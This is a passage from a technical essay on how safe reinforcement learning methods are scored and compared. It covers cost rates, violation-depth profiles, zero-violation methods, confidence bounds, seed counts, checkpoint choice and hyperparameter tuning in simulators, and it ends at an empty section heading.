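Eckel and colleagues warn that falls like those in the Velocity tasks make average costs "deceptively low", and that an agent might learn to end its episodes early. In their example, HopperVelocity, a one-legged robot runs under a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had lower cost returns than SAC-LB, an off-policy method with a barrier penalty, but TRPO-Lag's episodes were also much shorter.

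A simple correction is the per-episode cost rate, one of the measures in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022):

$$\text{cost rate}(\tau)=\frac{\text{unsafe steps in }\tau}{\text{steps in }\tau}.$$

Suppose one robot speeds for 40 steps and falls at step 50, while another speeds for 200 steps and stays upright for all 1,000. The first robot's cost return is a fifth of the second's, but its cost rate is 80%, compared with 20% for the second. Calculating the cost rate from the cost return requires only the length of each episode.

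The unsafe rate depends on whether the tester averages the episodes' rates or pools their steps. If one episode has 10 unsafe steps out of 20 and another has 10 out of 1,000, the average rate is 25.5%, but only about 2% of all steps are unsafe. Averaging gives short and long episodes equal weight, while pooling measures how much of the robot's total running time is unsafe.

EMCC also divides by episode length. In the first third of training on HopperVelocity, it was higher for TRPO-Lag (0.85) than for SAC-LB (0.76). Eckel and colleagues take this as proof that TRPO-Lag's early exploration was more dangerous. The difference in episode length supports this conclusion, but the gap in EMCC is weak evidence because TRPO-Lag's score uses the maximum over ten episodes, while SAC-LB's uses only one episode.

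Dividing cost by episode length doesn't reveal the failure when a robot falls at step 5 without ever speeding. Its cost return, cost rate and longest violation are all zero. A tester can find this failure only by checking how long the episodes lasted and why they ended, or by assigning a cost to the fall itself.

### Violation-depth profiles

The average cost is an area, and drawing the curve above that area shows what the average leaves out. For whole episodes,

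$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\int_0^\infty P(C\ge b)\,db .$$

For the grazing robot, the curve P(C ≥ b) is 1 up to b = 19, 0.5 from 19 to 20, and 0 after that. For the stalling robot, it is 0.05 up to b = 390 and 0 after that. The first curve is tall and narrow and the second is low and wide, but the area under each is 19.5.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this curve that also takes timing into account. With G_t for the cost accumulated up to step t and γ for a discount factor just below 1, their violation-depth profile is

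$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{G_t\ge b\}\right].$$

The profile's value at b, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the probability that the accumulated cost has reached b at a randomly chosen time, with earlier times more likely to be chosen. The area under the profile, multiplied by the same factor, is the policy's expected discounted cost. A tester needs the cost at every step to draw the profile.

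One method uses the profile to compare cost budgets with survival. Each unit of cost multiplies the agent's chance of "surviving" by e^(−λ), and rewards count only while the agent survives, even though the simulation itself can continue after a violation. If G is the total cost, the chance of surviving is the average of e^(−λG).

With λ = 0.05 and whole-episode totals, the grazing robot survives about 38% of its episodes and the stalling robot 95%, which reverses the CVaR ranking. If the stalling robot got stuck for 1,000 steps instead of 390, its average cost would rise from 19.5 to 50, but the robot would still survive 95% of its episodes. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy's survival at a fixed λ can stay the same while its average cost grows without bound.

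If each hazard step has roughly a 5% chance of wrecking the robot, the stalling robot is the safer choice, because an operator would lose one in 20 robots per episode instead of almost two thirds. If the damage grows with time spent inside a zone, as with heat, the grazing robot is safer. The average can't distinguish the two cases, and relying on the tail measures alone could lead an operator to choose the wrong robot.

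Survival and average cost agree when the profile has the form e^(−b/τ)/(1 − γ), where τ is now a constant, because the average discounted cost is then τ and the survival chance is 1/(1 + λτ). Milosevic and colleagues checked this on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with policies trained without constraints. HalfCheetah's profile came close to this form. The profile for the car's Button task was nearly exponential but started at the wrong height, and training for survival at a fixed λ on that task either missed the cost limit or lost most of the reward. Results for the Goal task with the simplest robot were inconclusive. Because a profile depends on the policy as well as the task, a policy trained to be cautious might give different results.

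### Budgets or zero violation

All the measures so far allow some unsafe steps. Researchers call a limit on average cost a soft constraint, and a requirement never to enter an unsafe state a hard one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that soft constraints are unacceptable in safety-critical industrial applications because any positive limit leaves a chance of violation. For example, a robot that avoids hazards in one episode can hit somebody in the next and still keep its average cost within the limit.

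Setting the cost limit to 0 is a poor remedy because it works badly in training. A policy's expected future cost is never negative, so meeting a limit of 0 requires an estimate of exactly 0, which neural networks rarely produce. An error of 0.01 makes a safe state look unsafe. Zhang and colleagues add that with a limit near 0, agents often either stop improving or exceed the limit anyway, because a single mistake in thousands of steps is enough to exceed it. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, lowering the limit sometimes raised the final cost of soft-constraint methods.

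Another option is a separate limit for each state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[c(s,a)\right]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

Checking the cost in each state detects a dangerous choice in one state even if the policy behaves well everywhere else. The check needs a reliable cost estimate for every state the robot may reach, including those missing from the data. It can also come too late, because when a robot is moving at full speed just outside a hazard zone, every available action may take it inside.

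Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected discounted future cost of each action, Q_c(s, a), to at most δ = 0.1. If γ is 0.99, a violation that is sure to happen 100 steps ahead contributes 0.37, which is above the limit, so the constraint rules out the action long before the robot reaches the hazard. Even so, when they compared five safe online methods on a simulated driving task, between 0.66% and 2.83% of the steps in an episode were unsafe.

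### Finding states where violation is avoidable

FISOR, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, starts, like FOCAL, by separating the states from which every violation is avoidable from the rest. It uses a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones, such as the depth inside a hazard zone, with distances outside it counted as negative. The feasibility value of a state is

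$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t),$$

the worst moment of the future under the policy that makes this worst moment as harmless as possible. If the value is at most 0, some policy can avoid every violation from that state, and the state is feasible.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a hazard zone, can't swerve, and needs 0.3 metres to stop. It can stop 0.2 metres outside the zone, so V_h* = −0.2 and the state is feasible. If it needs 0.8 metres to stop, it will end up at least 0.3 metres inside the zone, so V_h* = 0.3 and a violation is certain, although the robot hasn't incurred any cost yet. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, call such a state potentially unsafe and label each recorded step by the worst cost that follows it.

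In a state well away from danger, h can be clearly negative, so a small estimation error doesn't matter. This is the main advantage over a cost limit of 0. To avoid relying on unrecorded actions, FISOR estimates the minimum with expectile regression, a form of averaging that here gives more weight to low values among the recorded actions.

FISOR then learns by copying recorded actions, with some weighted more heavily than others. In feasible states, it gives no weight to actions that would lead to a violation and more weight to those with higher expected reward. In infeasible states, it disregards reward and gives more weight to the actions that keep the violation smallest. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part for infeasible states, normalised cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61 on the car's easier Button task and from 0.83 to 4.00 on its easier Goal task. So the robot must often have been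 in states that FISOR classified as infeasible, and much of its safety came from getting out of them.

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, combine safety and reward in one function instead of estimating them separately and switching between them. For a state x and a requested return z, they define

$$\hat V(x,z)=\sup_\pi\min\left\{\text{discounted return}-z,\ \min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\ell(x_t)\right\},$$

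where ℓ is negative in unsafe states. The result is zero or more exactly when some policy can earn at least z without ever entering an unsafe state. (The name comes from the epigraph, the set of points above a function's graph.)

Suppose that, ignoring discounting, the robot could reach 12 goals by a safe route or 20 by driving through a hazard. A request for 10 goals is feasible because the safe route can meet it, but a request for 15 is not, because only the unsafe route can. EpiFlow finds the highest feasible request, 12, by binary search. The policy then chooses actions that suit this request while staying close to the recorded ones. It learns to do this through flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic actions.

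DSRL's costs give these methods little information because they don't measure distance from danger. For the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Tayal and colleagues set ℓ to 25 whenever the cost is 0 and to −1 otherwise. A robot just outside a hazard zone gets the same value as one far from it, so the network has to infer the difference from what happened next in the data. Tayal and colleagues attribute EpiFlow's remaining violations to sparse data near the boundary of the safe region. Both methods aim to satisfy hard constraints, but neither can guarantee that it will with learned estimates, and Tayal and colleagues state that EpiFlow isn't formally verified.

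### Grading a zero-violation method by a budget

Zheng and colleagues grade FISOR by normalised cost, with the same limits of 10 and 5 as FOCAL. FISOR's normalised cost stays below 1 on all 26 tasks, and they call FISOR the only method in their comparison that guarantees satisfactory safety on every task. But the cost is zero, to two decimals, on only seven tasks. On the car's harder Push task it is 0.89, or about nine unsafe steps per episode, which is within the limit of 10 but does not meet the requirement of zero violations that the paper starts with.

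EpiFlow uses its cost limit of 10 only for reporting. An average cost well below that limit can still hide unsafe episodes, as Tayal and colleagues found in experiments with a simulated boat. With one setting of the learning algorithm, the boat completed 88.9% of its episodes safely and had an average cost of 1.95. This gives a normalised cost of about 0.2, even though one episode in nine was unsafe. The unsafe episodes averaged about 18 unsafe steps each. With the setting Tayal and colleagues chose for their main experiments, all episodes were safe.

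DSRL's ranking rule treats all costs below the limit the same, so a method does not rank higher for reaching zero cost. Methods designed to reach zero are better scored first by the share of episodes without any violation, then by the severity of the violations that remain. Tayal and colleagues report this share for the boat, but their main results use normalised cost.

Budgets are still appropriate for some costs. Zhang and colleagues name energy consumption and overuse of resources, and Milosevic and colleagues name fuel and total exposure. If each unsafe step in the opening example represented a unit of fuel, the grazing and stalling robots would use the same amount of fuel, and an operator would need to know only the average.

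A cost of zero may also be impossible. Ray and colleagues randomised Safety Gym's layouts so that a policy can't memorise a safe route, but some layouts may not have one. Tayal and colleagues evaluated all methods from 500 randomly chosen safe starting states per task, which removes some impossible cases but also makes the test easier than one with unrestricted starts. They also assume that each action has a single, fixed outcome. If outcomes are partly random, a dataset that records one outcome per action can't show the worst that could happen. Even the best policy that moves at all may then have some chance of a violation, and the designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

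Keeping violations near zero can also mean giving up almost all of the reward. On the car's easier Goal task, EpiFlow averaged about one unsafe step in ten episodes, but its normalised reward was only 0.02. FISOR earned 0.49 in its own paper, with about eight unsafe steps per episode. In EpiFlow's paper, FISOR also earned 0.02 at a very low unsafe cost, so the test conditions or settings account for at least part of the gap. If unsafe steps only wear the wheels, most operators would accept eight per episode for the higher reward.

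## How many test episodes a safety verdict needs

Whatever the safety measure, a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of episodes. The careful driver in the first worked example passed at a limit of 20 because its five episodes, with 3, 0, 31, 12 and 29 hazard steps, averaged 15. But the standard deviation across those episodes is 14.4, and dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of 6.4 for the average. From these episodes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the policy's long-run average is below about 29.

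If further episodes had the same average and spread, about 25 of them would bring that upper bound below 20. With an average of 19 instead of 15, it would take about 560. As a rough guide, the number of episodes needed is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\kappa-\bar C}\right)^2,$$

where s is the standard deviation between episodes and C̄ the measured average. The nearer a policy is to the limit, the more episodes the tester needs. DSRL's 20 episodes per policy can be plenty for a robot that averages two unsafe steps and far too few for one that averages 19.

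### Episodes, seeds and limits

DSRL's scores combine three sources of variation. A policy's cost varies between episodes because the layouts and starting positions change. Retraining with a new seed produces a different policy. The cost limit affects training for the methods that use it, and the tester also divides the measured cost by it.

The limits are fixed in advance, so only episodes and seeds involve chance. For S seeds and n episodes per policy at one limit, the standard error of the overall average is

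$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,n}},$$

where σ_seed is the spread between the policies' long-run averages and σ_episode the spread between episodes of one policy. Suppose these are 6 and 20 unsafe steps:

| Seeds | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 2.8 |
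| 30 | 20 | 600 | 1.4 |

With only three seeds, running ten times as many test episodes hardly helps, because the standard error can't fall below 3.5 no matter how many are run.

The number of episodes and seeds a safety verdict needs depends on whether it is about one trained network or an algorithm. An operator who plans to install one trained network needs many episodes of that network, and the other seeds are irrelevant. A researcher who recommends an algorithm is predicting how networks not yet trained will behave, which requires many seeds. The two verdicts can also differ. If one training run in three produces a robot with 54 hazard steps per episode and the others produce robots with 3, the algorithm just meets a limit of 20 on average, even though a third of its robots far exceed it.

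### A cost of 0.99 ± 0.57

In Liu and colleagues' results for PointPush2, the harder Push task with the simplest robot, BCQ-Lag wins because it has the highest reward of the safe methods. Its reward is 0.23 and its cost is 0.99 ± 0.57. If its cost had been slightly above 1, it would have counted as unsafe, and CDT would have won with a reward of 0.21 and a cost of 0.65.

According to the table's caption, the number after ± is the standard deviation over all 180 test episodes. If the 180 episodes were independent, the standard error would be 0.57/√180, or about 0.04, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.91 to 1.07. If all the variation were between the nine trained policies, the standard error would be 0.57/√9 = 0.19, and the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.43. Both intervals include the pass mark of 1, so the results don't establish whether BCQ-Lag's long-run score is above or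 below it.

Both calculations treat differences between the limits as chance, but those differences may account for most of the deviation. Suppose BCQ-Lag averaged 34 unsafe steps at every limit. Its scores at limits of 20, 40 and 80 would be 1.70, 0.85 and 0.42. These average 0.99 and have a standard deviation of 0.53, even with no variation between seeds or episodes. A deviation of only about 0.21 would then be due to chance. If all of it came from differences between the nine policies, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the interval would still include 1.

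If a method behaves the same at all three cost limits, dividing its cost by each limit alone produces a standard deviation of about 53% of the average. COptiDICE's costs on the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are 5.51 ± 2.93, 8.61 ± 4.62, 5.72 ± 3.04 and 7.99 ± 4.23. Each deviation is 53% or 54% of its average, so the deviations probably contain almost no information about variation between seeds or episodes.

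Other entries don't fit the caption. BEAR-Lag has a cost of 5.03 ± 0.0 on BallRun, the Run task with a ball. To score 5.03 at all three limits (10, 20 and 40), the ball would need about 50, 101 and 201 unsafe steps, but its episodes last at most 100 steps. BC-All's cost on PointGoal1 is 0.95 ± 0.07, but a method that never receives a limit should have a deviation of at least 0.5 there. Liu and colleagues may have averaged over the limits here before calculating the deviation.

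The deviation for BC-Safe on Walker2dVelocity, where the cost is 0.04 ± 0.32, must have been calculated differently, across individual episodes. Costs can't be negative, so nine policy averages with a mean of 0.04 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.14. Since the number after ± seems to mean different things in different cells, readers can't reliably turn it into a confidence interval. Publishing the nine policy averages behind each score would solve this.

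Of the table's 266 cost scores, 28 are borderline, between 0.90 and 1.10. It would be more careful to label a method safe only if its whole confidence interval is below 1, unsafe if the whole interval is above 1, and undecided otherwise. Some researchers would dislike having many undecided results, but the present labels don't distinguish a score of 0.99 from one of 0.01.

### When no violation appears

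The usual confidence interval fails badly when violations are rare. The stalling robot from the previous section, which gets stuck in 5% of its episodes, has a 36% chance of completing 20 test episodes without a violation. The tester would then record an average cost and standard deviation of 0, so the interval would contain only 0.

For a policy with a perfect record, the tester can instead calculate the highest violation rate that is still plausible. If each episode has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

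$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If n test episodes contain no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without one. If one episode does contain a violation, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. The same formula works for other definitions of failure, such as an episode with more than 20 unsafe steps.

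Tests of this size are feasible in simulation. On the Goal task, 3,000 episodes take up to three million steps. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second for Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks. At those speeds, the simulation would take between 3 and 17 minutes. Choosing the actions may take longer. At the speeds Keswani and colleagues reported for a running task, the test would take a little over an hour with FOCAL and about 15 hours with FISOR.

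The bound assumes that the episodes are independent, that the tester fixed their number in advance, and that nobody chose the policy because of its clean record. It also applies to a single policy, so sixty clean episodes pooled from three policies support the 4.9% bound only if all three have the same violation rate.

The tester should count training runs when making a claim about the algorithm. If three seeds all produce safe policies, the same formula with n = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe one. Ten safe policies out of ten lower the bound to 26%, and 59 out of 59 lower it to 5%.

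### Three seeds or ten

The best evidence on how many seeds researchers need comes from Tomilin and colleagues, whose *CRAX* benchmark runs on graphics processors, which makes repeated training fast. They trained eight online algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures combine reward and cost.

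If an interval for normalised cost extends 40% above and below the average, the average has to be below 0.71 for the whole interval to lie below 1. If it extends 22%, the average has to be below 0.82. The safety verdict for a method trained with three seeds that averages 0.9 is therefore undecided unless its cost varies unusually little between seeds.

Training runs can agree closely by chance. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, and a researcher who had stopped at three would have seen no sign of this. The interval also varied by task. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on two navigation tasks but still around 30% on three harder tasks, partly because some training runs failed to learn anything useful.

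Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds and 128 test episodes per final policy, or 1,280 episodes for each result. DSRL uses 60 episodes for each cost limit. Offline training may need fewer seeds, since every run starts from the same data and doesn't depend on what the agent happens to find while exploring. For the reasons above, nobody can check this from DSRL's published deviations.

### Averages that leave out the extremes

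With few runs, one unusual result can dominate an average. A common remedy is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularized it in reinforcement learning. Milosevic and colleagues applied the interquartile mean to both reward and cost across tasks and seeds in their 2026 experiments on Safety-Gymnasium.

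The interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of runs, makes sense for reward. A single lucky run can make an algorithm look much better than it usually is, and a reader interested in its typical performance loses little when the extremes are dropped. For cost, however, the highest quarter contains the runs that matter most. Suppose eight training runs produce robots that average 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 90 and 120 hazard steps. The plain average is about 31, but the interquartile mean is 7.25. If the limit is 20, the algorithm fails on the plain average but passes comfortably on the interquartile mean, because the latter excludes the two dangerous robots.

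The same thing can happen when researchers average over tasks. CPQ's mean cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks in DSRL is 1.12 times the limit, but the interquartile mean of the same scores is 0.91, which is under the limit. The interquartile mean leaves out CPQ's costs on the Run task with a drone (3.52 times the limit) and the Run task with a car (1.79 times the limit).

Trimmed costs still have a use, because they vary less from one experiment to the next and can show whether two methods typically differ. Milosevic and colleagues also check each method against the limit on individual tasks before comparing rewards, so their verdicts don't depend on the trimmed average. A safety table that includes interquartile means should print the untrimmed average and the worst run next to them. (Conditional value at risk does the opposite of trimming and keeps only the worst results.)

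Researchers often put a confidence interval around an interquartile mean by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the mean. They do this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values forms the interval. When there are several tasks, they draw separately within each one so that every task keeps its weight. They should draw whole training runs, because drawing individual episodes would treat 60 episodes from three policies as 60 independent results.

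Bootstrapping doesn't require costs to follow a bell curve, which helps because costs are often zero and occasionally large. But it can't produce a value outside the range of the original results. If three policies average 12, 17 and 19 unsafe steps, the bootstrap interval for their mean runs from 12 to 19, so the algorithm appears safely below 20. But the standard calculation for small samples gives an upper bound of about 22. If all three policies have no violations, the bootstrap interval contains only zero, and the tester again needs the bound for unseen events.

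### The final policy or the best one

During training, researchers can save the network at intervals as checkpoints, each of which is a different policy. Liu and colleagues report results for the final checkpoint, saved when training ends. Researchers can instead test many checkpoints and report the best.

In their experiments on simulated human walking, Milosevic and colleagues trained for 100 million steps with three seeds and tested every 200,000 steps, which gives about 500 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compared the simulated gait with recorded human walking over ten episodes per seed. They reported the checkpoint with the highest average across the seeds, following the protocol of the earlier method they compare against. Using a single checkpoint for all three seeds is stricter than picking the best one for each.

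The best of 500 measurements is still probably partly luck. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest reward would be about three standard errors too high and the lowest cost about three standard errors too low. A policy that really averages 25 unsafe steps, measured with a standard error of 2, would then appear to average 19 and pass at a limit of 20. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the true bias is smaller, but it grows with the noise. Picking the best checkpoint therefore tends to favour the method whose results fluctuate most.

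A tester can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and scoring it on a new set. Always scoring the final checkpoint avoids the choice, and an offline user without a simulator would probably end up with that policy. But the final checkpoint is not always the safest, and the verdict can depend on when training stops. On the Goal task with the simplest robot, neither of the two survival-based methods that Milosevic and colleagues tested met the cost limit of 25 after one million steps. After three million, one did, with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. If 11.4 is the standard deviation between training runs, it would take about 120 runs to show that the long-run average is below 25.

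### Copied baselines

Many papers copy baseline scores from earlier publications because retraining seven or more competing methods takes a lot of computation. A copied score keeps all the uncertainty of the original experiment, even when the new method is run with more seeds. This is a concern with DSRL because several of CDT's safe labels changed when Bai and colleagues retrained the method.

In the 2023 preprint of the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues complain that earlier safe-learning code, including Safety Gym's version of CPO, often fell short of the algorithms' potential. Many papers that adopted this code therefore understated how well the algorithms work.

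The preprint and the journal version of the DSRL paper don't provide two independent measurements either, because the journal version repeats the averages for individual tasks from the preprint's appendix and adds standard deviations. The preprint also contains two versions of the plot for the experiment with falsified episodes. Liu and colleagues note in the appendix that the plot there corrects the one in the main text, so anyone who reads only the main text will see the uncorrected plot.

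Transcription also introduces errors. CPQ's reward on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle task with a car is 0.71 in both the preprint's appendix and the journal version, but 0.03 in at least one machine-readable copy of the preprint's main table. The cost is 0.33 in all of these versions, so CPQ is still labeled safe, but the lower figure turns a strong reward into almost none. The average printed in the same table shows that 0.71 is correct. CPQ's rewards on the other four tasks in that group are 0.00, 0.03, −0.22 and 0.33, so the five average 0.17, as printed, if the Circle reward is 0.71, rather than the 0.03 they would average if it were 0.03.

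## Tuning and selecting policies with simulator returns

A published score also depends on how many policies the researchers tried before choosing one. Every offline algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the neural network's size or how heavily to penalise cost. Different settings produce different policies from the same dataset. The dataset doesn't show directly which policy is best, but researchers with a simulator can run every policy in it and keep the settings that score highest.

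In the same way, researchers can choose a checkpoint or the target reward that CDT needs at the start of each episode. Training stays offline because no simulated step enters the dataset. But these choices still bring information from the simulator into the final policy, and the published score then comes from the same simulator.

### How DSRL's makers tuned the algorithms

Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms in three rounds:

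1. They removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate and the network size, until the agent could do the task. They started from the defaults of Tianshou, a library of reinforcement learning software, and most algorithms needed only a few trials.
2. They set a cost limit of 40 and tuned the safety settings, such as the penalty coefficient in Lagrangian methods. They used a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values, and kept the combination with the best overall performance.
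3. They ran another grid search over settings that belong to one algorithm only, such as the number of attention heads in CDT's network.

The paper states openly that it judged the candidates by running them in the simulator, to test the algorithms' "maximum capabilities". It leaves tuning without a simulator out of scope because researchers are still working out how best to do it.

The tuning limit of 40 is the middle of the three limits in Safety-Gymnasium but the most lenient in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. Settings that work well at 40 may work badly at 10. So even with tuning in the simulator, DSRL's scores at strict limits may understate what the algorithms could achieve.

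In later papers, it is hard to tell whether every method got the same amount of tuning. Brahmanage and Kumar chose BCRL's settings by manual experimentation guided by Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings. For the competing methods they reran, they used the original authors' settings. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes some baseline results from DSRL's implementation and others from official code. Both practices are reasonable, but neither ensures that every method gets the same number of tuning attempts.

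Some selection happens after training. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the highest return among the safe agents or, if none is safe, the return of the agent with the smallest violation. This rule requires simulator scores for all the agents.

### Twenty unsafe candidates

Suppose a researcher trains 20 candidates, each with a true normalised cost of 1.1, and measures each cost with a standard error of 0.1. At a limit of 20, every robot averages 22 hazard steps, and the standard error is two steps. None of the candidates is safe. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single candidate has a 15.9% chance of scoring below 1. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

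$$1-(1-0.159)^{20}\approx 0.97 .$$

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one scores below 1 | Average of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.91 |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 0.88 |

On average, about three of the 20 candidates will pass. A researcher who follows DSRL's ranking rule then picks the one with the highest reward and reports it as safe. Running four times as many episodes per candidate would halve the standard error and lower the chance of any false pass among the 20 to 37%. Testing all candidates on the same layouts also helps, because their errors then tend to rise and fall together.

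Candidates differ in true cost, so a search also finds policies that really are better. Suppose their true costs vary around 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as that of the measurement error. The lowest of 20 scores then averages about 0.84, and the true cost of that candidate averages about 0.97. That true cost is just inside the limit, but half of the apparent improvement over 1.1 comes from measurement error.

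As with checkpoints, scoring the chosen policy on new episodes removes this bias. If all 20 candidates have a true cost of 1.1, the chosen one will fail the new test 84% of the time. The researcher has to accept that result, because going back to choose another candidate would make the new episodes part of the search.

New episodes don't help a user without a simulator, such as the hospital with its treatment histories. If the hospital picked one of 20 policies at random, its expected performance would be the average across all 20. Even a perfectly accurate score for the best policy can therefore be a poor forecast of what the hospital would get from the same algorithm.

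### How many policies a user can try

Many realistic cases fall between testing one policy online and testing an unlimited number. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) argue in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* that researchers should report how performance changes with the online evaluation budget, which is the number of trained policies a user can run before keeping the best.

Let V₁ ≤ … ≤ V_N be the measured returns of N policies trained with randomly chosen settings. If a user picks b of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the estimated return is

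$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that policy i is the best of the b picks. The formula gives the plain average when b = 1 and approaches the maximum as b grows. One round of training is enough to compute the whole curve.

Suppose that five settings of a complex algorithm produce robots that reach 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 goals, while plain cloning reaches 11 goals with any setting. A user who can run only one robot should choose cloning, because the complex algorithm averages 10. With two tries, the complex algorithm's expected best is 11.6 goals, and with five it is 13.2. A paper that gave only the best results would report 14 goals for the complex algorithm and 11 for cloning.

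Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found such reversals in results that another team had published for the one-legged Hopper robot. The table gives the expected best return for four of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Settings tried | 1 policy run | 2 | 4 | 8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
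| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of unrecorded actions, wins easily when the user can run all 30 of its policies, but cloning does better when the user can run only four or fewer. BREMEN overtakes CRR when the user can run eight. Cloning's score stops rising at 2,179 because the original team tried only three settings for it, compared with 30 for CQL. The usual comparison of best results therefore also favors the algorithm with more attempts.

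They then ran their own experiments on simulated energy management, finance and industrial control, giving each method the same search budget. Cloning was again competitive with CQL and another offline method when the user could run only a few policies.

These results may matter for DSRL, where BC-Safe came close to CDT under the ranking rule even though Liu and colleagues had tuned CDT in the simulator. Cloning has fewer settings to get wrong, so a user with only one try at choosing them might do better with BC-Safe than the published scores suggest. DSRL's table has results only for tuned settings, so it can't show whether this is true.

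Kurenkov and Kolesnikov measured return but not safety cost. They say they didn't investigate the risks of evaluation, and that their method has limited use in risk-sensitive applications because it focuses on the maximum. For example, if seven of eight trial robots drive through hazards and the eighth is excellent, the curve reflects only the eighth.

### A budget counted in episodes

Counting policies makes sense if a trial gives a policy's true average return, but a trial on a real machine produces one noisy episode at a time. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (*A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, 2025) therefore count episodes. They distinguish procedures that train one policy and deploy it without a trial from those that train several and use trials to choose among them. They argue that many papers do the latter without saying so, and with different amounts of tuning, so the reported scores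 are often not comparable.

They also define an offline method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. By this definition, a researcher who chooses new ranges for every task is proposing a different method each time.

For each algorithm and dataset, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They ran each policy for many episodes to find its true average return. Then they simulated 500 searches in which a user gets eight of the 20 policies and runs them one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm decides which policy to run next, favouring those that have done well so far and those with few runs. After any number of episodes, the user keeps the policy with the highest estimated return. The score is that policy's true average return, so lucky episodes can lead to a bad choice but don't inflate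 the score.

None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, which maximises estimated value while staying close to the recorded actions, had the best score at one or more budgets on five datasets. IQL, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better estimated results, did so on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth or beat cloning on any dataset outside simulated locomotion. Their inventors had tested them only on locomotion tasks.

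More trial episodes sometimes led to worse choices. On a Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. While the bandit was running each policy for the first time, it became more likely to choose a distractor.

Rare violations could have the same effect on cost. Suppose the stalling robot from the earlier comparison gets stuck for all 1,000 steps in 5% of its episodes. It then averages 50 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 19.5 for the grazing robot. Yet the stalling robot looks safer 95% of the time if a tester runs one episode of each, and 60% of the time if the tester runs ten of each.

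This protocol counts the episodes a user runs to choose settings, but it still leaves out the simulator results that can guide an algorithm's design. After seeing their results, Jackson and colleagues designed two new algorithms and tested them on the same nine datasets. One, TD3-AWR, replaces ReBRAC's copying rule with IQL's. It beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and lost at every budget on one.

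### Free resets and discarded trials

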